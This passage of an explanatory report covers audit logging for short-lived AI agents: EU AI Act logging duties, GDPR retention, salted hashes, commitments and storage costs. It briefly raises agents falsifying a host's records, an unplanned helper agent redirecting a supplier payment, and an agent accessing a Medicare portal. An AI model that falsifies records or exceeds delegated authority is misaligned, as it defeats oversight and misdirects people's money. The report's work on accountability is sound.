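Evidence on whether agents can falsify the host's records is the most likely to change minds. If the records stayed accurate even when agents had something to gain by falsifying them, a company could rely on its framework and use the payment system's log for spot checks. If agents regularly got false entries into them, the host would need a second witness for every action that moves money.

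Laboratory experiments can't show how operators behave when their own records embarrass them, so that evidence has to come from real cases. Australia has begun a forensic investigation of the Medicare access, with help from its signals intelligence agency. If Australia published the portal's request log for that hour alongside OpenAI's transcript of the same run, readers could compare the records of two parties with opposing interests and count what each left out.

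## How much to keep and who may link it

Records complete enough for that kind of comparison also expose people. To answer every question about the helper's 13 seconds, Ana's company would need her request, the agents' messages to one another, the invoices they read and the identifiers that link them. Those records would also show Ana's working day in detail. People disagree about how much of this a company should keep and for how long, and about who should be able to link the records.

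### The case for a full record

Nobody knows at 10:00:31 which detail will matter on day 21. A company can delete extra records later, but it can't recreate a task message it never saved. Some incidents come to light much later than Ana's. Services Australia's security staff found OpenAI's email 84 days after the agent had entered the Medicare portal, and a transcript kept for only 30 days would have been gone by then.

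A full record can also protect the person it describes. If the log shows only that an agent working for Ana redirected a payment, she is an obvious suspect. Her best defence is her request, which mentioned only paying invoices.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors don't satisfy the EU's AI Act where people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks. It says many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight rather than from a single bad output. That fits Ana's case, where the tool call may have been valid and the fault may lie in what one agent told another. It is less clear whether the Act requires records of these interactions.

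### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to allow "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs must cover events that help identify risks, monitor the system after release, and let the organisation using it check how it is working. The Act requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" but doesn't specify how detailed the logs must be.

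In the Act's 2024 text, Article 19 sets retention rules for the provider, which develops the system or puts it into service under its own name, and Article 26 sets them for the deployer, which uses it. Each must keep the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A company that builds agents for its own use could be both provider and deployer.

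None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses covered. The duties will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery.

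Ana's agents probably fall outside the high-risk category, since paying supplier invoices isn't on that list. If the company used the same framework to rank job applicants, the logging duties would apply to that system from December 2027.

Article 12 doesn't mention sub-agents, instances or delegation. It applies to the "system", whose lifetime could be years, while the helper lasted 13 seconds. The wording therefore supports two readings. A provider could argue that one log for the whole invoice system is enough, even if it doesn't record the helper separately from the third sub-agent. An authority could reply that starting an unplanned helper with permission to edit bank details is the kind of event that helps to identify a risk.

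The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The usage times come close to the start and end records that would help Ana's investigator, but the Act doesn't require them for other high-risk systems.

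### How long payment records must last

Financial law applies more directly to Ana's case. Kühlewind and Birkholz cite the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the EU's payment services directive, PSD2, as examples of rules that require companies to be able to attribute, authorise and audit transactions.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. In its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), it notes that EU anti-money-laundering law requires firms to keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after a business relationship ends. This would bind the bank that sent the misdirected payment, so the investigator could expect the bank to have a record of the receiving account on day 21 and for years afterwards.

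The bank's duty doesn't extend to Ana's employer, whose duties depend on national law. Germany's Commercial Code, for instance, requires businesses to keep accounting vouchers such as supplier invoices for eight years. That covers the 40 invoices, but it's much harder to argue that it covers the conversation in which an agent decided what to do with one of them.

### The case for keeping little

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by contrast protects information about identifiable people, so it covers Ana's request and her name in the delegation chain. It would cover the supplier's account number if the supplier were a sole trader, though generally not if it were a limited company.

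Two GDPR principles conflict with keeping everything in case it proves useful. Data minimisation allows a company to process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Storage limitation requires the company to erase that data once it has achieved the purpose and any legal retention period has ended. The EDPB adds that a log's own lifespan doesn't justify keeping personal data that long, so a company can't use its choice of a permanent log as a reason never to delete the data.

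Suppose Ana leaves the company on day 10 and asks it to erase her conversations with the coordinating agent. The GDPR lets a company refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim, but on day 10 no one has complained. The accounting rules require the company to keep the invoices but don't clearly cover the conversations. Unless the company had already set a justified retention period for investigating errors, it might have to delete them 11 days before the investigator arrives. A written policy of keeping conversations for, say, six months to investigate payment errors would put it in a far better position.

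Deleting late is also less safe than supporters of full records suggest. If an intruder copies Ana's conversations in the third month, the intruder will still have those copies after the originals are deleted in the sixth.

### Purposes as well as actions

Flanagan argues that agent records reveal more than browsing histories do. Visits to several airline websites suggest that someone is planning a trip. An agent's instructions might show that the person needs a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The record contains what the person wanted, the limits they were under and which decisions they were willing to hand over to the agent.

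The investigator needs to know Ana's purpose and limits to determine whether the helper exceeded her authority. Recording them may cause a modest loss of privacy for a clerk paying invoices. The loss would grow quickly if Ana also asked the same assistant about sick leave and the company's tracing system recorded both jobs under her name.

Flanagan worries most about identifiers that let different services match a person's activities. No single airline, clinic or employer in her example needs a full record of those activities, but a shared identifier would let someone assemble one. She gives no case of this happening with agents. Her evidence comes from the web, where tracking companies and data brokers already do it with much poorer information. That seems a good enough reason to design against it before the formats are fixed.

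Access controls alone may not be enough inside a company either. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose an optional search interface through which auditors could look up records by session, agent, tool, time or principal. A search by principal would return everything Ana had delegated. The company should at least restrict such searches and log who makes them and why.

### Four ways to hide part of the record

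Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that audit records contain an unusual amount of personal and confidential information. They outline four protections, which are so far suggestions for later specifications.

The company can log only a hash of the conversation and keep the text, which SCITT already allows. Action records can likewise refer to a tool's output by its hash. Outsiders can't read the text, but they can see when an interaction took place. If the company registers a burst of hashes every time it pays suppliers, a competitor reading the log could learn its payment schedule.

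**Different identifiers for different services.** Suppose the database host and the bank each receive their own identifier for Ana's job instead of one shared trace identifier. The company could derive them with a secret key k:

identifier for a service = HMAC(k, trace identifier, service name)

The company can recompute both values and join the two logs. The host and the bank can't join them from the identifiers alone, and an outside investigator would need the company's cooperation.

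Timing can undo some of this protection. Suppose a company starts 1,000 agents an hour at random times, or one every 3.6 seconds on average, and each agent calls both services at about the same moment. Someone comparing the two logs would find no other agent's call within a second either way about 57% of the time. Different identifiers therefore do little to hinder linking unless the company runs many agents.

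A service can encrypt an identifier, or a tool's output, so that only one named auditor can read it. The framework needs only the auditor's public key, so this works even for an agent that lasts seconds. But the company has to choose the auditor before the dispute, and the supplier may not trust that choice. If the auditor loses its private key, nobody can read the records, and a thief who copies the key can read them all. The encryption also has to produce a different result each time, even when the input is the same, because a repeated encrypted value could be used to link records.

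When the helper calls an outside database, the company's gateway could replace the list "ana, coordinator, invoice-agent-3, helper-7" with a random reference and keep the record of what it stands for inside the company. The database's host would then no longer learn Ana's name or the agents' names. The gateway would also have to replace the trace and parent identifiers, which would otherwise reveal roughly how large the job was and how its steps were arranged. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that people already use such traces to profile accounts and scout targets for attack.

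An opaque reference works for the host because, as Flanagan argues, a service can check an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. This is a problem for the supplier, who would depend on Ana's company to say what the reference meant even if the host provided a complete log. When the company creates the reference, it should register a hash of the mapping between the reference and the delegation chain, so that it can't invent a more favorable chain after the complaint.

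### Erasing a record from an append-only log

A tamper-evident log makes deletion detectable, which seems to rule out erasure. The way round this is to put nothing in the log that would need erasing. The company can do it with a salt, a long random value that it keeps secret:

1. At 10:00:32 the company generates a new 32-byte salt s for the helper's record r.
2. It stores r and s in its own database and sends the hash c = H(s, r) to the log.
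3. On day 21 the investigator takes r and s, recomputes c, and checks that c is in the log.
4. When the retention period ends, the company deletes r and s, including any backups.

The log still contains c, so its other entries still verify, but nobody can connect c with Ana's job by guessing at the record.

The salt is essential because without it, someone who knows everything in a record except an eight-digit account number could find the number by guessing. There are only 100 million possibilities, and a graphics processor that tries 10 billion hashes a second could test them all in a hundredth of a second. A random 32-byte salt would force the guesser to also try up to 2^256 salts. Each record needs its own salt, because a company that used one salt for everything would have to destroy all its evidence to erase one record.

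The EDPB also discusses cryptographic commitments, which fix a value without revealing it. In a well-known version, the Pedersen commitment, the log receives

C = gᵐ hˢ,

where m is a number representing the record, s is random, and g and h are public values in a suitable mathematical group. For every possible m, some s gives the same C, so C reveals nothing about the record even to someone with unlimited computing power. A salted hash can't promise that. The drawback is on the evidence side, because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could find a second record to fit the same C. For records that matter for only a few years, an ordinary salted hash is probably the more sensible choice.

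An identifier such as ana/job-5312 would leave Ana's name in the log after the company had erased everything else. The EDPB warns that event logs, receipts and transaction identifiers can themselves be personal data. The log should therefore contain a random identifier, and the company should store the list linking that identifier to Ana where it can delete the list.

A company that feared the supplier's claim could also delete one salt and say that its retention period had ended. This excuse is less plausible if the company registers its retention schedule in advance and logs the date and reason for every deletion. A court could then ask why the helper's record disappeared before the others from the same minute.

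### Whether regulators accept the leftover hash

The EDPB conditionally accepts keeping a hash or commitment after the original data is deleted, but doesn't promise that this is lawful. While the company holds the original data, the EDPB treats even a salted hash as personal data. After the company deletes the salt, the hash "should not be linkable to the original data", as long as the algorithm is sound and nobody leaked the salt. The EDPB is more confident about commitments. If the scheme hides its contents perfectly, nobody can use the commitment to recover or recognise the data once the data and the random value are deleted.

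According to the guidelines, an anonymised entry can lose all its meaning but stay in place so that others can verify the remaining entries, which is what a log's operator would want. If the designers did not plan for deletion, complying may mean deleting the whole chain, which for Ana's company would destroy the proof for every other job.

The same guidelines are more cautious elsewhere. One passage favours keyed hashes and commitments over storing the data itself, while another advises against registering hashed personal data on a blockchain at all, because it is so hard to erase. Anyone who doesn't need a blockchain's strong integrity should consider other tools. The EDPB (2026) declined to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant in its report on the public consultation.

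Athenas Zephyr Consulting asked in that consultation whether a hash counts as anonymous once its secret salt is gone. The final guidelines don't clearly confirm that it does. In *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, the law firm Slaughter and May calls this a missed opportunity.

The answer may depend on who has the hash. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, reports in *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026) that the EDPB's new anonymisation guidelines take account of *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The case concerned comments that an EU banking agency had passed to the accounting firm Deloitte, labelled with codes that only the agency could match to names. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the draft follows the court in accepting that the same data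 can be personal for one party and anonymous for another.

On that approach, c could be anonymous data for an outside log operator that has no realistic way to obtain the record or the salt, and personal data for Ana's company until the company deletes both. That would make outside logs much easier to run. But the draft isn't final, and in its blockchain guidelines, adopted the same day, the EDPB calls the hash personal data without saying for whom.

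A transparency log run by one operator isn't a blockchain in the EDPB's sense, which involves many parties holding copies. The EDPB leaves chains run by and for a single organisation partly outside its guidelines, though it still expects that organisation to justify its choice and suggests that the same protections could help. An authority assessing Ana's log would probably reason similarly, but it doesn't have to reach the same result.

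### Storage for 1,000 agents an hour

Cost could make this dispute irrelevant if full records were too expensive to keep. No measured sizes for short-lived agents' records have turned up, so the following estimate rests on assumptions:

- The company runs 1,000 agents an hour, day and night, or 24,000 a day.
- Each agent produces eight audit records of 500 bytes, about the size of Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample action record.
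- Each agent reads and writes 100 kilobytes of text, which the company saves once.
- Some companies also save one 500-kilobyte scanned invoice per agent.
- Each hash takes 32 bytes.

| What the company keeps | Per agent | Six months | Eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes only | 256 bytes | 1.1 GB | 18 GB |
| Audit records | 4 KB | 18 GB | 280 GB |
| Audit records and text | 104 KB | 457 GB | 7.3 TB |
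| Audit records, text and scans | 604 KB | 2.7 TB | 42 TB |

Records with text take about 400 times as much space as hashes. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, storing even the largest amount in the table costs only about $850 a month. A company with this many agents can afford to keep everything, so we can't rely on storage costs to protect privacy.

Logging every model call in full can multiply these figures, because each call resends the whole conversation. If the conversation grows evenly to 100 kilobytes over ten calls, the logs take 550 kilobytes instead of 100. The framework can avoid this by saving only the new text from each call.

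The first row is useless alone, because a hash can confirm a record but can't reproduce it. For a company like Ana's, it seems reasonable to keep the text for six months, keep the short audit records for as long as the related accounting documents, and leave only salted hashes in the log after that. Six months would have covered both Ana's 21 days and the 84 days in the Medicare case. If a fraud surfaced in the second year, the investigator would know which agent made the edit, but probably not why.

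### What would settle it

The final anonymisation guidelines could remove much of the legal doubt by stating whether a leftover salted hash is anonymous once every copy of the record and the salt is gone. A court could later confirm or reject that position. If the hash were not considered anonymous, companies would have to use logs that they could eventually delete in full, perhaps by starting a new one each year.

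How much evidence is enough is a separate question, and authorities can't enforce Article 12 against stand-alone high-risk systems before December 2027. The most useful early case would involve a provider whose logs identified the system but not the sub-agent that caused the harm. If an authority accepted those logs, companies would have little legal reason to record each instance. If it rejected them, companies would need to know whether a delegation record was enough or whether they also had to keep the agents' messages. A civil court hearing the supplier's claim might set a different standard, since it would judge which side's account was more convincing rather than whether a log met the Act.

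Researchers needn't wait for either. In a trial with planted incidents, like the one suggested for naming schemes, they could give some investigators the audit records alone and others the records with the full text. If the first group found the cause nearly as often, a company would struggle to show that it needed to keep every conversation. Researchers could also give a second team only the logs held by outside services and ask it to work out who had requested each job and why. The team's success rate would measure the exposure Flanagan describes. Repeating the exercise with opaque references and separate identifiers would show how much protection they add.
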